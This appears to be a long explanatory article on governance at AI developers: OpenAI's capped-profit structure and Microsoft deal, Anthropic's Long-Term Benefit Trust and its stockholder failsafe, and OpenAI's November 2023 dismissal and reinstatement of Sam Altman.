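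On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff of around 100 into it. In the announcement, the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, so OpenAI would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and on attracting talented people. They wrote that no existing legal form struck the right balance between raising that capital and serving the mission.

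OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute money or work in return for a share of the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, so its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, and the investors had no vote on who sat on the board. According to TIME, Altman helped design this structure, in which directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits.

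The board had eight members in March 2019. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman worked for the company. The five who did not were Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the technology executives Adam D'Angelo and Shivon Zilis, and Tasha McCauley. Musk had left the board a year earlier. Only a minority of directors, at most three of the eight, could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including every decision to pay out money to investors and employees.

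These were serious safeguards against self-dealing, and few ordinary companies have anything as strict, but they depended on what counted as a stake. OpenAI listed Hoffman's charitable foundation among its investors while Hoffman sat on the board, and it didn't explain in the announcement whether the rule counted the foundation's stake as his.

OpenAI clearly warned investors that they might not make money. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork opened with a warning, in a large purple box, that the partnership might never make a profit and that the nonprofit was free to put all the cash back into research. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

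The announcement also said that OpenAI hoped its structure would last until it had completed its mission, but that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". OpenAI was committed to the mission but kept the freedom to redesign everything else, including the limits on profit. It has also changed the wording of the mission, six times in nine years by Gioino's count (*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026).

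### How the cap worked

OpenAI capped each investor's total return at a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time.

To see when the limit matters, suppose the $10 million bought a right to 1 percent of everything OpenAI would ever pay out, which would value the whole company at $1 billion. The 1 percent and the two outcomes below are invented, and the example ignores later investors, who would reduce the first investor's share.

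| Total the company pays out | 1 percent of it | The investor receives | The nonprofit receives from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

In the first outcome, OpenAI is a great success, but the investor makes 20 times the original stake and the cap has no effect. In the second, the nonprofit takes 90 percent of what this stake earns. The cap takes effect once the company has paid out $100 billion, 100 times what it was worth when the investor bought in. Very few companies ever achieve that. An investor who reached the cap after ten years would have earned about 58 percent a year. According to Hodson, DeepMind's first backers, including Peter Thiel, made a return of 5,000 percent when Google bought the company. That is about 50 times their money, or half of what OpenAI's first investors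 could have kept.

The founders set the cap this high because they thought extreme success was likely enough to plan for. If they built AGI, they expected it to create orders of magnitude more value than they would owe to investors and staff, and they wanted most of that value to benefit everyone. The cap would then leave a great deal for humanity. With more ordinary returns, OpenAI LP was close to a normal start-up with an unusual board, and some critics made roughly this complaint when it launched. The founders' assumption looks less strange now. By 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so anyone who had invested at a valuation below $3 billion would have had a paper gain of about a hundredfold, before dilution.

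The cap also did little to change what investors wanted OpenAI to do. Until their returns reached the cap, they had the same incentives as ordinary shareholders, so in the earlier example of the risky launch they would still have favoured launching. The cap determined who would receive the profits if they became enormous, but restraining the company was still the board's job.

OpenAI negotiated the profit cap, set as a multiple of the investment, with each investor in advance and expected lower multiples in later rounds. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* collects reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap would double in less than four years. OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

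### Microsoft's money

In July 2019, four months after creating the partnership, OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft. Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that this did not contradict OpenAI's principles, because OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license what it built and would not grant a licence that went against the mission. Microsoft was not among the first-round investors, whose returns were capped at 100 times their investment, although The Conversation later gave the same figure for Microsoft.

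Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board. In terms of formal rights alone, the scheme was doing well. A company worth about a trillion dollars had agreed to pay for research that eight people, most of them with no financial stake, could redirect or stop. Microsoft's rights also excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. DeepMind's Ethics Board had a similar power over Google. Both boards' strongest right applied to a technology that did not yet exist, but Microsoft and Google already had influence through products and the bills they paid.

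Microsoft's influence over OpenAI grew quickly. OpenAI needed ever larger supercomputers to train its models, and Microsoft built them. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the technology behind GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT was developed. By 2024 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models for its own products, but it also had other businesses, whereas OpenAI had no other source of computing on that scale.

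The Danish foundations avoided this problem by limiting their companies' growth to what the companies' earnings could fund. OpenAI's founders had ruled that out in the Charter because they believed a laboratory that fell behind could not influence how AGI turned out. They also paid their staff with stakes in the partnership, which gave them a reason to care about the company's market value, whatever was written in the purple box.

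The board's legal powers stayed about the same between 2019 and 2022. It could still dismiss the chief executive, refuse a licence or withhold payments, and no investor could outvote it. But using these powers would have done more damage each year. In 2019 a board that halted the company's work would have upset about 100 employees and a few patient investors. By the end of 2022 it would have put at risk the supercomputers, a multibillion-dollar partnership and the savings of the people doing the research. The board had no fund large enough to replace Microsoft and no agreement that would keep the staff from leaving if they sided with the chief executive, as nearly all of them did when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

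## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2021 to spring 2026

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI's founders, they believed that a developer had to build frontier models, the most capable of the day, to do useful safety research. But they set up a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary investors rather than putting a nonprofit in charge, and then gave outsiders who own no shares in it the power to elect some of its directors.

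Anthropic planned the trust from the beginning, and in 2021 it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its Series A, an early investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to look for weaknesses in the legal design and search for members. It also reworded its mission. Willison (2026), a software developer, compared versions of the charter and found that the 2021 version defined the company's public benefit as developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording is closer to long-termism, although either phrase could cover almost anything an AI company might want to do.

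### A trust without beneficiaries

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, explained how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In a normal trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as a family's savings for the children, and those people can sue if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware permits. Its trustees hold property to achieve a purpose, and nobody has a personal claim to it. That purpose mirrors the company's own, so the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. They therefore have duties beyond safety, and would break the Trust's rules if they ignored the shareholders altogether.

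The trust's property is a special class of shares, Class T, which Anthropic created in May 2023 when it closed its Series C investment round. The shares have almost no financial value, but they let the trustees who hold them elect and remove some of the directors, at first one of five, then two, then three. Shareholders with voting stock choose the rest, and Anthropic reserved one of those seats for investors in the Series C and later rounds.

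The Trust gained the right to elect directors in stages, as time passed or as the company raised money, whichever came first. It would be able to elect a majority on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, if that was earlier. A reader quoted this rule in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Large investments, mostly from Amazon and Google, brought the date forward by two and a half years. TIME reported in May 2024 that the Trust could then elect one director, and that the number would rise to two in July and three in November.

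Anthropic said it phased in the Trust's power because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and thought a young company works better with fewer people to consult. It expected stronger checks to become worthwhile as its products affected more people.

The Trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the original five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms. Like the directors of the Novo Nordisk Foundation, they choose their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They hold no equity in Anthropic, which later explained that it pays them only for their time and service.

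### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove their share of the directors. They cannot veto a product launch or run the business. Nor can they dismiss the chief executive, the president or any other employee, as a spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* in December 2023. That was still true when Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

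Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to work through the board, where the change would need a majority. They could try to persuade the directors they had elected and, if those directors refused, remove them and elect others. Until the Trust had elected a majority of the board, at least one director chosen by somebody else would also have had to agree.

Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrate on extreme events. It hoped, for example, that they would give the company's leaders a reason to test new models carefully for catastrophic risks, even when the leaders were tempted to rush to market first. Anthropic described the Trust as, in effect, "a different kind of stockholder". Its influence is indirect, because directors who know the trustees can remove them have a reason to care about what the trustees want, just as directors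 of other companies care about what shareholders want.

To do this well, the trustees need to know what the company is doing, and they can ask it for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense that far exceeds the benefit. The trustees also receive advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Since July 2024, Anthropic has had to give them five calendar days' notice before it sells or transfers stock carrying half or more of the votes. That might be enough time to replace a director, but it is a short time to investigate a buyer.

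### The failsafe

Morley and his co-authors described three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, before the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. There is also a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Neither the lawyers nor the company published the size of that supermajority in 2023.

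The figures became public in June 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI developers' safety practices, obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware. He published the wording in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders can reach the threshold in two ways, and both became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust's last seat phased in. The preferred stock in the table below is the kind investors usually buy in private funding rounds.

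| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Route 1: three groups must all agree** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Over 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Over 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Over 50% | At least 75% |
| **Route 2: all voting stock together, without Class T** | At least 75% | At least 85% |

Suppose the founders held 20 percent of the votes and everyone else held 80 percent (the real split was not public). Until November 2025, the others could have reached the required 75 percent without any founder. Since then, they would have been 5 points short of the 85 percent they needed, and the first route also requires most of the founders' stock. As long as the founders hold more than 15 percent and vote together, nobody can use the failsafe without them. The founders can't use it alone, because both routes require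 investors' support.

The charter also requires at least 75 percent of the board to approve any change to the provisions on Class T stock. That means four directors on a board of five and six on a board of seven, so two directors can block a change in either case. Once the Trust had two loyal directors, it could in principle protect itself from such an amendment, even if nearly all the stockholders wanted one.

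That is hard to reconcile with a failsafe that works without the trustees. Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic might have been describing a separate document, the Trust Agreement, which was not public. The agreement might contain an easier way to weaken the Trust, so readers could not tell from the charter alone how secure the trustees were.

The Trust Agreement also determines who can sue the trustees, since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could. Morley and his co-authors wrote that the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a sufficient percentage of the equity for a sufficient period, but they didn't give the percentage or the period. A minimum period would at least stop a hostile investor from buying shares and suing right away. The public has no right to sue, although the Trust exists partly for its sake. Stockholders have much more reason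 to sue trustees for neglecting profits than for neglecting safety.

### The claim that this is steadier than OpenAI's model

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that his company's checks and balances made it much harder for such a crisis to happen.

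Their argument rests on who can dismiss the chief executive and what duties those people have. At OpenAI, nonprofit directors with no duty to increase shareholders' profits could do so. At Anthropic, that power belongs to the directors, not the trustees, and the directors must take shareholders' financial interests into account. Investors also elect a director, so they should hear about a serious disagreement before it leads to a dismissal. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI policy adviser who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that the founders wanted stability and did not want their company to fall apart.

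The extra layer probably makes a sudden dismissal less likely. But Hadfield, who supported the experiment, said she could see the same thing happening at Anthropic. A PBC director can lawfully put the mission ahead of short-term profit, so the duty to shareholders would not stop a determined board from removing a chief executive it thought dangerous. The design also does not prevent staff from leaving with him or a cloud provider from taking his side, and those pressures defeated OpenAI's board.

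Anthropic was also speaking both to investors, who wanted to hear that the trustees could not disrupt the company, and to people worried about AI, who wanted to hear that they could. If Israel was right that nothing like OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic, the Trust might also be unable to remove a chief executive who deserved to go.

### The argument that the Trust is powerless

Some people in the EA movement and on LessWrong, a discussion site where many readers worry about AI risk, suspected that the Trust was mostly for show. The best-known statement of this view is AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which Stein-Perlman wrote before he had seen the charter. Anthropic had not disclosed the shareholding thresholds for overruling the trustees, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to meet those thresholds.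 The Trust should have elected a director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic had not announced whether the Trust had done so or who was still a trustee.

Stein-Perlman inferred from the secrecy that the details were probably embarrassing, since Anthropic could easily have published a percentage. He accepted that somebody might need to intervene if the Trust collapsed or abused its position, and suggested that Anthropic could let an independent auditor read the agreement and report on it. His argument would apply even if stockholders never used the failsafe, because trustees who expect to lose their powers may avoid doing anything that stockholders dislike.

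Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who calls the failsafe a "kill switch", describes the same mechanism and approves of it because he thinks it makes the arrangement workable. In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he said that guardians who fear being thrown out will back off when investors strongly object. They can still push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far". Stein-Perlman worried that safety might require going further than investors would accept.

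The thresholds help to decide between them. They also suggest a weakness that neither emphasised, which is that the Trust, on paper, protects the mission better from outside investors than from the founders. If the founders hold enough votes to block the failsafe, investors who want faster launches cannot use it against trustees whom the founders support. The Trust is much more exposed if the trustees quarrel with the founders, because the investors might well side with the chief executive, as they did at OpenAI, and founders and investors together could meet the threshold. They might still need the board's 75 percent, depending on the Trust Agreement.

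The charter only slightly reassured Stein-Perlman. He found no major loophole, but warned that he was not a lawyer and might have missed one. He still had questions about the Trust Agreement and about who held which shares. The prospectus of October 2026 partly answered the question about shares. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the new share structure gives Amazon and Google stock without general voting rights, but the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

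Anthropic's defenders on the forums replied that the critics were misreading the dates in the charter, which were the first days on which the trustees could fill a seat, not deadlines. They thought it was sensible to spend some months finding the right person. They also argued that executives might influence the choice by recommending candidates, but the trustees made the appointments, and nobody could easily take that right away.

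Some critics accepted that the trustees had formal control but doubted that they would use it. The trustees all had demanding jobs elsewhere and depended on the company for most of what they knew about it. These critics wanted the Trust to employ its own full-time staff, including a safety researcher whom Anthropic could not fire. They also wanted Amodei to promise his employees that he would not fight the board if it tried to remove him. This last proposal addresses the central problem, because a chief executive's strongest defence against removal is the loyalty of his staff, which no voting threshold affects.

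### Trustees and directors, 2023 to 2026

The Trust has had high turnover. Of its five founding trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in spring 2026.

| Trustee | Position on joining | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | From 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
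| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, an EA organisation | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | From June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | From January 2026 |

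Christiano resigned before taking a senior job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Nobody replaced him or Matheny until Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, so the trust had only three of its five trustees for over a year. The number fell to three again in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar had joined and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Both praised the company's leadership as they left. Later in the year the trustees added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, which left one seat empty.

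With three trustees, two are a majority and could choose a successor trustee or remove a director of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A group this small can agree quickly, but a single resignation or friendship can greatly affect its decisions.

The trustees were also slow to fill the board. Their first director was Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, whose election Anthropic announced in May 2024, about eight months after the planned date. The Trust could elect a second director from July 2024 but did not appoint Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, until May 2025. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) quoted Shah, who cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Hastings had also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft.

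The board now had five members, two of them appointed by the Trust. The others were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. The Trust had been entitled to appoint a majority since November 2024, but it could do so only if one of those three left or the board grew.

Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* noted that the announcement did not identify who had appointed him. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, to 14 April 2026. Anthropic announced that the Trust had chosen Narasimhan and that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. A majority of the seven-member board is four, so Liddell must count as one of the Trust's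 directors, along with Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan.

The Trust got its board majority about 17 months after it first had the right to one, but 13 months before the last date Anthropic had promised in 2023. The worry that the majority would never come was therefore wrong. The delay still had a drawback, because for those 17 months the company raised money and released models under a board that could outvote the Trust's directors. This matters less if the trustees were content with how that board was doing, as they may have been, but they did not explain the delay publicly.

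### From AI safety to policy and business

Most of the original trustees were not AI safety specialists. Only Christiano worked as a technical safety researcher, though TheWrap counted at least two trustees, Christiano and Robinson, with links to effective altruism. Both had left by January 2026. Their successors know about national security, law and economics, and Cuéllar has some background in AI policy, having co-led California's working group on frontier models. Of the four directors the Trust has appointed, three have been chief executives of large companies, and none is known for work on AI safety. Zvi concluded from the prospectus that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

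There are good arguments for choosing such people. The trustees hire directors, and the directors oversee managers, so judging character and running institutions may be more useful than understanding neural networks. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where companies routinely wait years for evidence of safety before they can sell anything. In a crisis, investors and employees might listen to a former central banker or state supreme court justice when they would dismiss a researcher from a small movement. Specialists have conflicts of interest too. Christiano had to choose between overseeing an AI company and working for the government body that would test its models.

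The guardians' hardest decisions require a technical judgment about how likely a model is to cause a disaster. In the earlier example of the risky launch, the right decision depended on whether the chance was one in 100 or one in 10,000. A trustee who cannot judge the evidence must rely on someone who can, and at Anthropic most of those people work for Amodei. The board has the same problem, because the director who knows most about AI risk is the chief executive, whom the others are supposed to supervise. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic later gave the board a safety and risk committee and put Narasimhan and Liddell on it. Both have experience of large, cautious institutions, but neither could easily tell whether a reassuring safety report had left something out.

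Independent advisers could make up for much of this. The trustees already have the right to ask the company for resources, which could pay for experts who report only to them. Without such help, the change in membership makes the trustees better at noticing ordinary misconduct, such as a dishonest executive or a badly run board, than at noticing when honest and capable managers have underestimated a danger.

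## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 because they no longer believed what he told them, a complaint that any board might have about a chief executive. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him were giving up their seats. Much of the detail came out only in 2025 and 2026, when the people involved testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI and lost.

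### Six directors

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. They considered several AI safety specialists, including Paul Christiano, who became one of Anthropic's first trustees that year. Helen Toner, a director who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, testified that Altman generally preferred people with a commercial start-up background and that he had contributed to the deadlock. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes her testimony among other extracts from the depositions.

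That left six directors. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not, and held no equity in it. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. A majority of six is four, so acting against Altman and Brockman required the votes of all four other directors.

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025, he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when directors left in 2023. He took his concerns to the three independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots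 in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman for a long time. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

### Five days

On Friday the four directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to keep his job. OpenAI's announcement (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors' work, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive immediately. Brockman resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted three more departures that day, including the director of research, Jakub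 Pachocki.

Altman's supporters organised over the weekend. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Meanwhile, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run both. Sutskever recalled that on a call, Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the merger. Toner called it an option worth considering among a set of difficult ones, according to the trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

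On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days earlier, wanted to rehire them both. The board instead gave her job to Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it was ready to hire their colleagues too. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Sutskever, who had written the case for dismissing Altman.

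The two sides settled on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. The other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four existing directors to stay. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

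### Legal power and practical power

A board has legal power over a decision if the law recognises its right to make it, and practical power if the people who must carry out the decision or live with it will go along. OpenAI's directors had legal power to fire Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, testified that a nonprofit board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Altman got his job back without going to court because the directors lost the practical power to keep him out.

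- They had no successor who would defend the decision. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, but she was working for his return by Sunday.
- They had no public explanation beyond a single sentence about candour. Toner first described the directors' reasons at length in May 2024, six months later.
- They had not prepared the staff. Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".
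- They had no substitute for Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) recounts.

Nadella testified that he feared the departing staff would start a rival company, and that he wanted to "hang onto the band" one way or another. His offer to hire them gave employees somewhere to go together, which made their threat to leave believable.

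The timing was very bad for the board because employees were about to sell some of their stakes to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An engineer might have held a stake worth $3 million at that price and planned to sell a third of it. The engineer's figures and the 80 percent fall in value below are invented.

| Outcome | Cash now | Remaining stake | Total |
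|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns and the sale goes ahead | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| The board prevails, the sale collapses and OpenAI loses 80 percent of its value | Nothing | $0.6 million, with no ready buyer | $0.6 million |
| Staff move to Microsoft, which buys their stakes at the old price | $3 million | Nothing | $3 million |

The engineer would lose $2.4 million if the board won and nothing otherwise. Signing the letter also carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, since the company could not punish everyone. As in a bank run, each person who left would make OpenAI less valuable for those who stayed, so even an employee who thought the board was right had a reason not to be among the last to leave.

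The third outcome was a real possibility. While Microsoft was discussing hiring most of the staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying them for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The lower figure averages more than $30 million per employee, although the stakes were certainly very unequal.

The staff who signed the letter were not necessarily motivated by money. Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested equity, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing it and that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. Loyalty, fear for the company and their own savings all gave staff reason to sign. We can't tell from the letter which mattered most, and the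 board would have had to overcome all three.

### What the directors said afterwards

Toner said that the dismissal followed a pattern of behavior concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single act. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about it, according to the same live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

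Toner gave other examples. Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, but had not told the others that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. In April 2023 he proposed that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest, although D'Angelo's company did not meet the board's agreed test for one. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise the company more actively. Altman also considered contributing several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board, but dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

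McCauley confirmed six incidents that had influenced her. Four of them concerned safety:

- Altman had delayed the appointment of a safety expert to the board.
- He had said that an internal safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which she counted as a misrepresentation.
- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without that board's review.
- He had said that, according to the legal department, the newer GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review.

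The other two were the unannounced release of ChatGPT and Altman's claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley said was false.

Sutskever's testimony supports the charge of dishonesty but weakens the evidence for it. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had not checked the stories in his memo with the people they concerned, and that it hadn't occurred to him to do so. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had once thought he knew, but only from second-hand accounts, and that the experience had taught him how important first-hand knowledge was in such matters. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

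Murati later supplied some of the first-hand evidence. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quoted her saying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". She added that the problems continued after he returned. Her account shows that the memo had some basis, even though its author never checked, but it doesn't settle the particular claims about safety reviews.

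### Altman's account and the WilmerHale review

Altman denied the central charge, telling the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. He also said he had returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning, which included the departure of the old directors. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

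The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate in December 2023. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, though not a full report. WilmerHale found that the old directors had described their reasons accurately and had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without holding a full inquiry, notifying the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to answer. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

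Both sides could cite the review. It found that the board was not obliged to dismiss Altman, but a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so the review left open whether the decision was wise. It did not find that Altman had been honest, and the published summary does not go through the incidents one by one.

The review's independence is also open to question. Taylor and Summers chose the firm, and they got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she remembered it, Taylor had mentioned that he and Altman had known each other a long time. Zilis complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened. But Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent.

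The two accounts seem to conflict most over safety. WilmerHale concluded that the decision to remove Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, yet most of McCauley's six incidents involved safety reviews or safety expertise. Both accounts can be true if the directors did not think any particular product was too dangerous, but thought they could no longer rely on what Altman told them about safety checks. The summary describes this as a loss of trust, and McCauley would probably agree, but the summary makes the dispute sound more personal than her testimony does.

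After the review, the board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat, less than four months after the previous directors had removed him. It also appointed three experienced executives as directors, set up a whistleblower hotline and a committee on OpenAI's mission, and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she had worried the directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

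### A failed structure, or a sound one used badly?

The case against the directors is strong. They had months of complaints and a senior executive who could confirm many of them. They could have hired a law firm to check the memo, put the charges to Altman, and asked Murati whether she would stand by the decision before giving her his job. They could also have told the staff about two or three of the incidents. Employees could have weighed an accusation that Altman had misled the board about safety reviews against their loyalty to him, but they learned almost nothing from "not consistently candid". The directors lost their main source's support in two days, and a different voting structure would not have helped them.

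But some of these mistakes were hard to avoid. Altman was a director and knew most of the people an inquiry would have had to interview. If one of the four had changed sides, the vote would have been tied at three to three. By Toner's account, Altman had already tried to move D'Angelo off the board. In the autumn, he and Sutskever discussed removing Toner, which Sutskever supported at one point. The directors therefore had reason to fear that a slow, fair process would end without a vote. Secrecy protected their majority but kept them from preparing anyone for the result.

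A better process would also not have changed who controlled the money. At an ordinary start-up, the large investors usually have seats on the board or hear from it before it dismisses a founder. They can block the dismissal, but if they agree to it, they help make it work. OpenAI's investors had no seats, and Toner confirmed that the directors had not consulted any of them. Microsoft therefore had no part in the decision and a strong reason to reverse it.

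The board probably lost so quickly and completely because it handled the firing badly. With a documented case and a willing successor, it might have kept enough of the staff to survive the week. But the structure left it little room for error. Part-time directors had to plan in secret against the most popular person in the company, just before his colleagues were due to be paid. Ordinary boards also face loyal staff, but they don't usually have to protect the public from their own investors.

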